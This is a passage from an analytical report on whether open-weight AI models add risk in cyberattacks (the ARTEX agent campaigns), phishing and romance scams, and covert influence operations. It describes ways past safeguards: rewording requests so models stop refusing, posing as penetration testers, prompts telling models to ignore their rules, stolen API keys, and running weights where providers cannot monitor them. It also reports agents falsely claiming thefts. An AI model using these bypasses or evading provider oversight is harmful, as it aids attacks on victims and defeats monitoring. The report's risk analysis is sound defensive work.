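This makes refusals a weak defence, but a closed provider can also watch what each account does over days or weeks and close those that seem to belong to intruders. Hackers therefore benefit from open weights mainly by avoiding that monitoring. Fine-tuning seems to matter less, since it added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability in OpenAI's tests, and the attackers of autumn 2026 appear to have used standard releases.

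### What a provider can see

Companies pay specialists to break into their computer systems and then fix the weaknesses they find. This is called penetration testing, and only the owner's consent separates it from a crime. A provider can't tell from a prompt whether the owner has consented, just as it can't tell from a photograph whether the person shown has. An image service can refuse all nudity, but a provider that refused all security work would turn away the people who protect hospitals and banks. Intruders also use the language of legitimate testing. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) found that AI agents in real intrusions had labelled their own work as penetration tests.

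Most attacks also consist of steps that look ordinary individually. Network administrators list the machines they look after, test passwords and copy databases as part of their jobs. Anthropic analyzed how attackers used its models and found that the most dangerous attackers differed from the rest in the techniques they asked for. But it expects this difference to become less useful for identifying them, because attackers are building software that joins many small requests into a complete attack, and the provider may see only the requests.

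A record of the whole account gives a provider more evidence of misuse. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) lists some results. Microsoft and OpenAI disabled accounts belonging to five government-linked groups in February 2024, and OpenAI had disrupted more than forty malicious networks by October 2025. In 2025, Anthropic also detected a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that was using its models, and shut it down after it had run roughly 80 to 90% autonomously.

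A closed model did much of the work in that campaign, so its refusals must have failed to stop many harmful requests, as supporters of open models can fairly point out. But Anthropic could see what the group was doing and stop it. If the group had run the same model on its own machines, Anthropic could not have read the logs or closed the group's account.

A provider can ban an account only after misuse starts, but the ban can still prevent most of the harm. Suppose a group plans to attack 200 organisations and the provider closes its account after 20. Even though the model refused no requests, the provider has prevented 90% of the planned attacks, unless the group opens new accounts or finds another model. It is hard to know how close real providers come to this, because the published cases include only the attackers they caught.

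A provider can also vet its customers and offer its strongest hacking abilities only to those it trusts. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that it was too late for this because open-weight models had caught up with the best closed ones. According to Uren, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also believe that nobody can keep such abilities from malicious users any longer. If open models lag by about four months, as Mozilla estimates, vetting still gives defenders a little time.

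### The ARTEX attacks

ARTEX is a program that directs language models through a penetration test. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), someone using the name Autumn-27 published the code on GitHub in July 2026 and intended it for authorised testing. The operator supplies a target and an objective. One AI agent divides the objective into tasks, and other agents carry them out and record what they find. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator has to connect it to an open or closed one.

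ARTEX is open source, but that is separate from whether a model's weights are open, since an attacker can use ARTEX with a closed model or use an open-weight model without ARTEX. The program's history still illustrates how hard it is to recall something once people have copied it. Its developer withdrew the code after attackers used it against South Korean banks, but it clearly kept spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers have since found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the code left GitHub. The number of panels does not equal the number of attackers, since one person can run several panels and some may belong to legitimate testers.

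Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (CrowdStrike, 2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, identifies computers that an attacker used in a campaign against South Korean financial institutions. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organisations this attacker reached, so other people may have been behind some of the seven breaches.

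A second campaign was much larger. An espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to the Chinese state began using ARTEX on 17 October, and over the next 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies.

Reports of how many of these attacks succeeded differ widely. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that at nine organisations, CrowdStrike confirmed what the intruders did after getting in. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports about 140 compromised targets, including those where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded. The true figure is probably between the two. CrowdStrike had not seen Vapor Panda use AI tools before, and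 the group's list of targets grew when it used them.

Other attackers were active at the same time. Microsoft linked ARTEX to another Chinese group, Storm-0940. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Chinese-speaking hackers used a similar program, Cairn, in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. McCarthy and Ramati found that companies disclosed another twenty related incidents in about three weeks to 23 November, and they stress that ARTEX users are often unconnected.

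Some of this increase may come from better detection. Attacks with ARTEX leave obvious traces, so investigators who know what to look for can now recognise attacks they might have attributed to people a few months earlier. Many of the counts also come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, but public agencies describe a similar trend. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, and called ARTEX one example of a broader shift.

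### Old weaknesses and cheaper attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. On 24 November, it published advice on defending against them, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses involved "are new or novel". The agency added that the AI agents' tools offered nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers likewise told Kapko that only the speed and scale of the attacks were new.

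The models can add risk by finding old weaknesses, which often survive because no attacker has had time to look for them. The NCSC says that an attacker with AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Meyers said that a human intruder typically types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX can exceed 1,500. That speed lets the same number of people try many more targets, though harm doesn't rise 37-fold because agents waste many of their commands.

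The formula for the gap misses this, because it measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For cyberattacks it makes more sense to count each attacker's successes over a month:

successes = (time available ÷ time per target) × chance of success per target

Suppose an attacker has 100 hours a month (the numbers here are invented). Working by hand, the attacker spends 20 hours on each target and succeeds one time in ten, so they try five targets a month and break into one every two months on average. With AI agents, each target takes one hour of supervision, and the chance of success falls to one in twenty. The attacker can now try 100 targets a month and break into about five, ten times as many as before, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed.

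Here q is the share of attackers that a closed service stops, u is an attacker's monthly successes with the model, and s is their monthly successes with the best substitute. The gap is still q(u − s), plus any gain from fine-tuning. If an attacker had five successes a month with the model and 0.5 working by hand, and a closed service stopped 80% of attackers, publishing the weights would add 0.8 × (5 − 0.5) = 3.6 successes per attacker each month. If the stopped attackers could switch to an earlier open model that gave them four successes a month, publishing would add only 0.8.

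The security company Check Point found some evidence of what such attacks cost. Its *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counts 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, 1,608 of them still running and open to the internet. The operators of ten had accidentally exposed their entire databases, including their conversations with the agents. The table shows three of these operators' campaigns, as described by Antipov (2026) in *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ*.

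| Aim | Length | Cost of running the models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal certificates for signing iPhone apps | About two weeks | $700–1,500 | Over 300 certificates, of which three worked |
| Steal cryptocurrency | Four days | No figure | Nothing |
| Steal accounts for a video game | Five days | $180–360 | About 6,000 working accounts |

The working game accounts cost three to six cents each, while each usable certificate cost several hundred dollars. In the cryptocurrency campaign, some models reported thefts that had not happened. But operators who pay this little can afford many failures, and most of these operators did little more than set the goal and ask for updates. They had also left their databases open to the public, so more careful attackers may get better results.

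These figures have no comparison group, so they do not show what the same people would have achieved with older software. A case from earlier in 2026 suggests that the agents have improved. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker investigated by Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks. In a session in May, the agent's own attempts to break in failed. The attacker stole some data manually but never gained full control of a target. By October agents were getting into organisations with little help, although the targets and attackers were different.

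The NCSC says these attacks are easy to detect and that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. But John Hultquist of Google told Sabin that thieves may only need to take something valuable before anyone stops them, and the FBI has seen some intruders gain high-level access in under three hours. The number of attacks also strains the people who respond to them. McCarthy and Ramati, who work for the security company Wiz, report that requests for its help have tripled, and Hultquist said that some firms were turning cases away. When responders are busy, even a clumsy intrusion can last longer and do more damage.

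### Where the models ran

The evidence so far suggests that AI added a good deal to these attacks. Open weights added to the harm only if a closed service would have stopped some of the attacks, so it matters which models the attackers used and where those models ran. The table combines the accounts of Coker, Zorz, Antipov, Poireault and Vehent.

| Attackers | Main model | Other models | Where the main model ran |
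|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean bank campaign | DeepSeek v4.1-flash | GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6, possibly Claude | Unclear |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek | A commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify | Unclear |
| Operators of the ten exposed ARTEX servers | Mostly DeepSeek Flash models | Claude Opus 5.5 and other Chinese models | Probably a hosted service |
| Individual investigated by Unit 42 | DeepSeek | Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, with limited use of Claude Code and Codex | Unclear |
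| Group investigated by Kaspersky | Unnamed | None named | Reportedly the attackers' own server |
| APT28, a Russian group, in 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | None named | Hugging Face's hosted service |
| China-linked group observed by Google | Unnamed open-weight models | None named | Cloud systems that the group had hacked |

Claude's role in the South Korean case is uncertain because the attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A Claude Code session is therefore not proof that the attacker used a Claude model. However, Coker reports that the attacker asked Claude for help finding Telegram groups that trade in stolen Korean data.

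DeepSeek's models appear most often, and anyone can download them. Vehent correctly concludes that suspending accounts no longer works as a defence when attackers run open-weight models on their own machines, but gives no evidence that the ARTEX attackers did this. The Cloud Security Alliance, which Vehent cites, said only that they could have.

The reported cost of the certificate campaign suggests that this operator, at least, paid for a hosted service. The campaign used 36 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in about two weeks, or close to 30,000 a second. Running a model at that rate would take specialised hardware. Hosts usually charge by the token, and the reported $700–1,500 comes to just two to four cents per million tokens, so there would be little reason to buy or rent the hardware. This is only a clue, because the $700–1,500 may be Check Point's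 estimate and not an actual bill. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It says the group used DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM" (large language model), which could mean that the group bought access to both.

If DeepSeek or another host was running the model, it could have kept logs and closed accounts, but it either missed the attacks or did not act in time. In that case, the host's lax oversight let the attackers misuse the model, much as X's did with Grok users, and the downloadable weights may have played no part. Even a diligent host would have had to act quickly to interrupt a campaign that reached 200 organisations in 11 days.

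The open weights would still matter if DeepSeek became stricter, because hackers it banned could switch hosts or run the model themselves. Users Anthropic bans from Claude have no such alternative unless they get someone else's access. Open weights therefore limit what hosts can achieve by monitoring in the long run, even if the attackers of 2026 didn't need to download anything.

The best example of attackers relying on the weights is the group that Google saw running open-weight models inside hacked cloud systems, where no AI provider could monitor their use. The Kaspersky case, a series of attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, may be another. But the statement that the model ran on the attackers' server could also mean that the server ran the attack software and sent requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

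In the ten exposed databases, according to Antipov, Check Point saw refusals only from Claude Opus 5.5, and the operator who received them switched to Chinese models. So a closed model recognised at least some misuse, perhaps because an agent has to know its goal and some goals are plainly criminal. But the refusals achieved little, because the operator could use other models. Such examples are rare, and this one involves a single careless operator. A more careful one might have got further with Claude by posing as a penetration tester.

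The individual investigated by Unit 42 had set up models from DeepSeek and four other Chinese developers. If only one of the five had kept its weights private, it would have made little difference to this attacker. Anthropic had called GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk, but keeping its weights private would likewise have made little difference to the South Korean campaign, where it only played a supporting role to a DeepSeek model. If none of the five developers had published weights and all had monitored their customers well, the attacker in the Unit 42 case would have had far fewer options.

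### Stolen and resold access

The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency gave no figures for how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. If anyone can buy access to a closed model from an illegal reseller, keeping its weights private provides less protection than it seems to.

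To use a closed model, a program needs a key, which works like a password. Anyone with the key can use the model, and the key's owner gets the bill. Sabin reports that Amazon found hackers using ARTEX to steal such keys and then using the stolen access for further attacks. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that Amazon used decoy servers to detect the hunt for keys. This is good evidence of what attackers want, but it can't show how many working keys they have.

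Stolen access defeats a provider's identity checks and makes bans less effective because the attacker can switch to another stolen key. But the requests still reach the provider, which can refuse them, look for patterns in them and cancel the key. The key's owner may also notice an unexpected bill. Resellers could make the patterns harder to see by spreading one customer's requests over many accounts.

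In the invented example, a closed service that stopped 80% of attackers left a gap of 3.6 successes per attacker each month. If half of the attackers it stopped could buy working access from a reseller, it would stop only 40%, and the gap would fall to 1.8. The provider could stop some of these buyers by finding and cancelling the resold accounts, which it could not do if it published the weights.

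The low price of open models may limit the demand for stolen access. A criminal who can run a five-day campaign on cheap models for a few hundred dollars saves little by stealing a key, so the main reason to steal one would be to use a more capable model. But that model might refuse to help, as Opus 5.5 did. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told Sabin that open-weight models were becoming nearly as capable as the best models, which makes stealing access less worthwhile.

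Stolen computing power can also make open models more dangerous. The group that Google observed ran its models on its victims' computers, so it paid nothing for hardware and no AI company was monitoring its use.

### What is left of the 2024 verdict

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models for finding software flaws as low, partly because they knew of no successful misuse. That reason no longer holds, because by the autumn of 2026 attackers were using open-weight models in real intrusions, with agents that could change their plans when something failed.

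Their argument that a closed service would prevent little has held up better. Closed providers still struggle to tell attackers from testers, and state-sponsored spies made considerable progress using Anthropic's models in 2025. But the argument was about requests to find flaws in code, which defenders make all the time. A provider can notice much more when an agent carries out a whole intrusion, as Anthropic's shutdown of the espionage campaign and Opus 5.5's refusals both suggest.

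The verdict also assumed that defenders would keep their advantage. But according to Martin, David Chismon of the NCSC has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* likewise warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, though it says they can still do a lot with it. Part of the reason is probably that mistakes do more harm when defenders make them. A criminal's agent that falsely claims to have carried out a theft wastes a few dollars. A defender's agent that falsely claims to have fixed a flaw can leave a hospital exposed, and one that shuts down the wrong machine can do as much damage as an intruder.

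The rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024 no longer describes cyberattacks in general. The events of 2026 do not show that it was wrong at the time, since it covered only the models of that time and one part of an attack. Open models taken together now seem to add considerably to the risk, because they give attackers cheap help that no single company can withdraw. One more release adds little unless it is much more capable than the open models that hackers already have.

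Defenders also benefit from open models. A bank can use one to search its own code for flaws without sending that code to an outside company, and no provider can mistake its staff for criminals and cut them off mid-test. It is harder to say how much this adds to what closed models already offer. In Witts (2026), *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, an NCSC official says that the British government is using AI to find flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find. But the official was talking about the most advanced models, and most of those are closed. Someone also has to fix the flaws once they are found. If good security practice could have prevented nearly every attack the NCSC has seen, many of the victims needed people to fix flaws more than they needed another tool to find them.

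## Fraud and scams

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 per victim, according to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025). Language models can do much of a fraudster's writing, but keeping a model closed probably prevents little of this harm. A provider can sometimes tell that an agent is breaking into a network, whereas a fraudster may ask only for a polite email or a customer-service script, which is deceptive because of who sends it and why. Cloned voices are a partial exception, because a provider can check whether the speaker agreed to the cloning.

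### What a filter can catch

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, found that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers dropped the word "phishing". The models never refused to look up personal information about the targets.

Romance-baiting is even harder to recognise. The scammer spends weeks or months winning someone's affection or friendship, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested three filters that Meta, OpenAI and Google offer to developers. The test used 250 week-long conversations, written by GPT-4.1, from the early, friendly stages of such scams, along with conversations from two cruder kinds of fraud. Meta's filter flagged 98% of the tax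 scams, which use threats and urgency, and 76% of the scams in which a buyer pretends to have overpaid. None of the filters correctly identified any of the romance scams. OpenAI's flagged 19% of them, but only because it mistook harmless remarks for abuse.

So q need not be low for every kind of fraud. But the scripts that Meta's filter caught are short and easy to reuse, so scammers hardly need a model to write them. The test also judged each message on its own, while a provider can use other evidence too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attacker who used Google's Gemini to search for email addresses and login details, and soon afterwards sent phishing emails to all of those accounts. Google shut down the attacker's access, though apparently only after it had seen the phishing. It could link the searches to the phishing because it tracks attacks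 as well as running the model, and many AI companies are less able to track attacks.

### Phishing experiments

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), people clicked links in GPT-4's emails much less often than links in emails that followed an expert's rules for deception. In the 2024 experiment, AI and human experts did equally well. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large test of personalised AI-written phishing, on the staff of a German university. The table gives the share of people who clicked.

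| Study | People | Generic emails | AI-written emails | Emails by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | About 4% | 10% | 24% |

The 2024 tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Each group had only about 25 people, so either rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The human experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tool researched each person and wrote to them individually. In the 2026 study, a researcher wrote 100 individual emails, spending seven minutes on each, and got more than twice the models' click rate.

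Czybik and colleagues ran only open-weight models on their own hardware, because they assumed an attacker would want secrecy. The models were small, and in an informal trial ChatGPT compiled better profiles of the targets. The local models also struggled to lay out an email properly, so the researchers fine-tuned one on sample phishing emails from GPT-4o, a closed model. The fine-tuning mostly helped a small open model do what a closed one could already do, which suggests f is small for phishing.

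Running the models locally saved little money. Each email cost about three cents, compared with four cents using the closed models in the 2024 experiment. The larger saving was in labour, since the local models took 45 seconds per email without human help.

Personalised emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, partly because of who received them. The personalised emails went only to staff with information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. Among staff with information online, about 6% clicked on generic emails, so personalisation added nearer four clicks per hundred emails than the six in the raw comparison. If closed services stopped one phisher in ten (an invented figure), publishing the weights of a model like this would add about 0.4 clicks per hundred emails. It would add less if those phishers could use an earlier open model,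 and many clicks never lead to a theft.

None of these three experiments compared emails from open and closed models under the same conditions. Heiding and Lermen came closer. They first gave six models 40 requests each for messages to deceive older people, some blunt and others with a cover story such as security research. The closed models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to help. The other four, two closed (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) and two open-weight (DeepSeek v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick), each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one of the four request categories. Compliance depended more on the developer's choices than on whether it had published the weights.

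The researchers then sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, 12 of whom clicked on at least one. Emails from Meta's models got 8 clicks from 91 messages, Grok's got 3 from 83, and Claude's got 1 from 22. DeepSeek's 40 messages and GPT's 33 got none. These numbers are too small to rank the models, and the emails used different templates. But nothing in the results suggests that phishers need open weights. Even Claude, one of the two most reluctant models, wrote an email that got a click, and a phisher can send one successful template to thousands of people.

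### What criminal chatbots run on

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have offered chatbots that supposedly answer any request, under names such as WormGPT. Several have turned out to run on closed models, so these products don't prove that criminals depend on open weights. The table draws on The Decoder's *Cybercriminals are upgrading WormGPT with new AI models*, CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, Google's account and Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026).

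| Chatbot | What it ran on | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Original WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J | Open |
| WormGPT variant advertised in October 2024 | Mixtral | Open |
| WormGPT variant advertised in February 2025 | Grok | Closed |
| Xanthorox | Several commercial products, including Gemini | At least partly closed |
| Unnamed service whose code leaked | A Mistral model | Open |

Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private, self-hosted AI, used Google's Gemini. Google disabled the accounts behind it, but the sellers could replace Gemini with another model, and their customers might not notice.

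Even the sellers who used open models made little use of the weights. Like the Grok variant, the Mixtral variant relied on written instructions telling the model to ignore its usual rules. The service in Kommersant's report told a Mistral model to pose as an AI without limits, and the model mostly paraphrased public articles on cybersecurity. The service advertised that it could generate shape-shifting viruses, but it could not. Of the more than 4,000 people who registered, about 200 paid. Some of these businesses seem to make their money by cheating other criminals.

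Some customers, however, evidently still find refusals enough of a nuisance to pay for such chatbots. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a seller was offering one called Luciferus by subscription, as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude, and that the security company Sophos found it could write malware.

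### Scam compounds and automated conversations

Romance-baiting takes far more labour than phishing. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations. Most were trafficking survivors whom criminal groups had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built their trust through text messages. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

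From late 2024, the researchers asked the insiders they interviewed about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies. Their managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. That fear makes sense for an app but not for a downloaded model, which suggests that these groups had not thought of running one themselves. Unlike the CSAM offenders on dark web forums, who avoid cloud services because providers keep logs, these scammers typed their victims' messages into ChatGPT every day, usually hiding only their location.

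Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the trust-building alone. For a week, 22 volunteers each chatted with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Roughly ten volunteers (about 46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The result suggests that a closed model could build this kind of trust in 2025, despite its developer's safeguards. It does not show that AI outperforms professional scammers, because the human partners were university staff with six hours' training, and they recommended a different app.

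Cost seems to have held automation back. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through an API. Cheap open models could change this. As a rough calculation, suppose an automated scammer sends each target 50 replies a day for 60 days, and the model processes 5,000 tokens of instructions and earlier messages for each reply. That makes 15 million tokens per target. At four cents per million tokens, about the most that the ARTEX certificate campaign seems to have paid, each target would cost 60 cents. At a hypothetical price of $3 per million, each would cost $45. If one target in 500 paid, finding a victim would cost $300 at the lower price and $22,500 at the higher one.

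Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so either price could be profitable. But scammers now drop people who have little money or reply too seldom, because building trust takes so much labour. At 60 cents each, these people would be worth pursuing too. The formula for the gap would miss much of this harm because it treats the number of attempts as fixed. A closed developer can also sell a small, cheap model, but open weights allow many hosts to compete on price and leave no single company able to cut the scammers off.

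Privacy could also become more valuable to scammers. A provider cannot identify a scam from one affectionate message, but it might notice an account that conducts hundreds of courtships with the same life story and turns each of them towards investments. Gressel and colleagues recommend detectors that analyse whole conversations. If closed providers used them well, q would rise, and scammers would have a reason they do not have today to move to open models. Scammers could also use the model only for messages that don't mention money, since senior staff already handle the rest.

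### Cloned voices and swapped faces

A voice-cloning service can check that the person being cloned has consented. Before copying a voice, it can ask the speaker to read out a randomly chosen sentence, then compare the result with the recording the customer uploaded. This would stop a scammer who has only a clip of someone's grandson from social media. The provider does not have to recognise fraud in the script, so q could be high even if the script looks innocent. But a service that only asks customers to tick a box confirming consent, as nudify sites do, will stop hardly anyone who is willing to lie.

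Tse and colleagues note that a closed provider can also embed a hidden marker in the audio it generates, but this protects a victim only if a bank or telephone company looks for it. Someone running an open voice model can avoid both the consent check and the marker. The added risk of open models for impersonating a particular person may therefore be closer to that for intimate imagery than to that for phishing.

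How close depends on what else the scammer could do. Fraudsters already use text and email to pose as relatives in trouble, so s is well above zero. Once a convincing open voice model is available, another adds little risk. Fraud cases are poor evidence on either point, because someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone can't tell what software made it.

Live face-swapping is common in romance-baiting. At least three quarters of the 34 insiders described brief video calls in which a worker's face was replaced to match the photographs the victim had seen. Gressel and colleagues do not identify the software. A consent check would stop a scammer from using a stranger's face, but it would be less effective against an invented character, because the group could use the face of someone who agreed or was forced to agree. Some operations also put a stand-in on camera for a few minutes, which needs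 no AI. Both facts suggest that open weights add less risk here than they do for voice cloning, where the voice has to sound like a particular person.

### Defences at delivery and payment

Kapoor and colleagues argued that AI-written phishing adds little risk where spam filters catch it as readily as human-written phishing. The German study supports only part of this argument. The study's emails bypassed the university's commercial filter during the experiment, but when the researchers tested the filter separately, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails. The filter seems to have treated human and AI writing alike, but it missed nearly all the emails of both kinds. Real campaigns are easier to catch once a pattern appears, and the researchers note that their own reuse of sender names would have exposed their campaign.

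Language models may make better phishing filters. In the 2024 phishing study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which would be too high for an office email filter.

Other defences work after the victim has believed the message. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough. Banks can stop a suspicious payment regardless of which model, if any, wrote the email. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's experiment told them about nearly losing money to a real scam not long before, when the bank declined the transaction.

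Some of the other things a scammer needs are cheap. Gressel and colleagues report that identities for setting up fake profiles cost $70 to $100, and one trafficking survivor had heard that a copy of a trading website cost a little over $200. Moving the money is riskier, but the same paper cites an estimate that scammers laundered more than $75 billion in cryptocurrency over four years. The main limit on romance-baiting may therefore be the labour of talking to victims, which language models do well. AI could increase this kind of fraud a great deal. Open weights may account for little of that increase, however, because scammers have managed with ChatGPT so far.

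## Influence operations

Much covert propaganda, like a fraudster's email, deceives people about who sent it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes by people who hide who they are or what they want. The message itself may be true. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity prices. Their posts linked to genuine news stories.

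An influence operation has to write its material, run accounts or websites that hide the material's origin, get people to see it, and change what some of them think. Language models clearly help with the writing. If the other stages limit what an operation achieves, publishing a model's weights adds little risk.

### The case for a small gap

Political text is lawful and looks ordinary, so a closed service can hardly filter it, which keeps q low. People can write propaganda without a model, so s is close to u. The hard part of an influence operation is getting attention, so u is also low.

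Closed services refuse some political requests. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ChatGPT would not help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. It also refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. In both cases, the users had made their aims obvious. But ChatGPT wrote comments and articles for many other operators, including a group that asked it to hide any sign that they were Russian.

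As with fraud, a provider can learn more from a whole account than from a single request. Several operators had ChatGPT edit reports to their superiors about their covert work, and one described its accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a platform with coordinated comments. So q may be fairly high for careless operators, even though it is low for most single requests.

People are a good substitute for AI in writing posts. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-written content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments, which suggests that AI mainly saves labour. Governments can afford that labour. The user in the Takaichi case wrote of 300 people working on such operations in a single province. Copying existing articles is even cheaper. A Russian front called the International Burke Institute filled its website with research by supposed experts, but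 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked came from elsewhere on the internet.

Small groups may depend more on AI, especially for running accounts. In 2025 Anthropic banned a business that had used its model Claude to coordinate more than a hundred fake social media accounts for paying clients. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that the fake accounts reached tens of thousands of real accounts.

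The Takaichi campaign shows how little a refusal can achieve. About two weeks after ChatGPT refused to help, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had probably used another model instead, since one account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. There was also little harm to prevent, because most of the campaign's posts on X got no reaction and the most popular cartoon that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

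The best evidence that reach is the bottleneck comes from Rybar, a pro-Russian network with a large following. One of its operators had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six different X accounts each published one. The most successful post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The posts were worded differently, but that can hardly explain a 2,600-fold difference in views.

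### What closed providers have caught

OpenAI rates most of the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform and reaches no real audience, to 6. The table shows six cases from 2026. The last case draws on Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) and NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

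| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against US technology policy and tariffs | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Posts promoting its website | Few views for most posts, but 10,000–20,000 followers on most of its Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Rybar | Posts and batches of comments | 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch | High 3 |
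| Probably Russian campaign in Africa | Articles and Facebook posts | About 3,000 followers on its largest known page, and articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Campaign defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Articles and comments | A few hundred followers per page, and articles on Argentine news sites | Low 4 |
| Social Research Center, a Russian front in Latin America | Internal reports | Stories in news outlets, according to the operators | 5 |

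The operations with the highest ratings got their stories into real news outlets. NPR reports that OpenAI reached the same conclusion from comparing the campaigns described by the Russian and Iranian operators it banned in October. The Social Research Center, the first operation OpenAI rated at 5, seems to have needed AI the least. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the center's published research came from local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. But the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, so AI may have helped with some of the stories.

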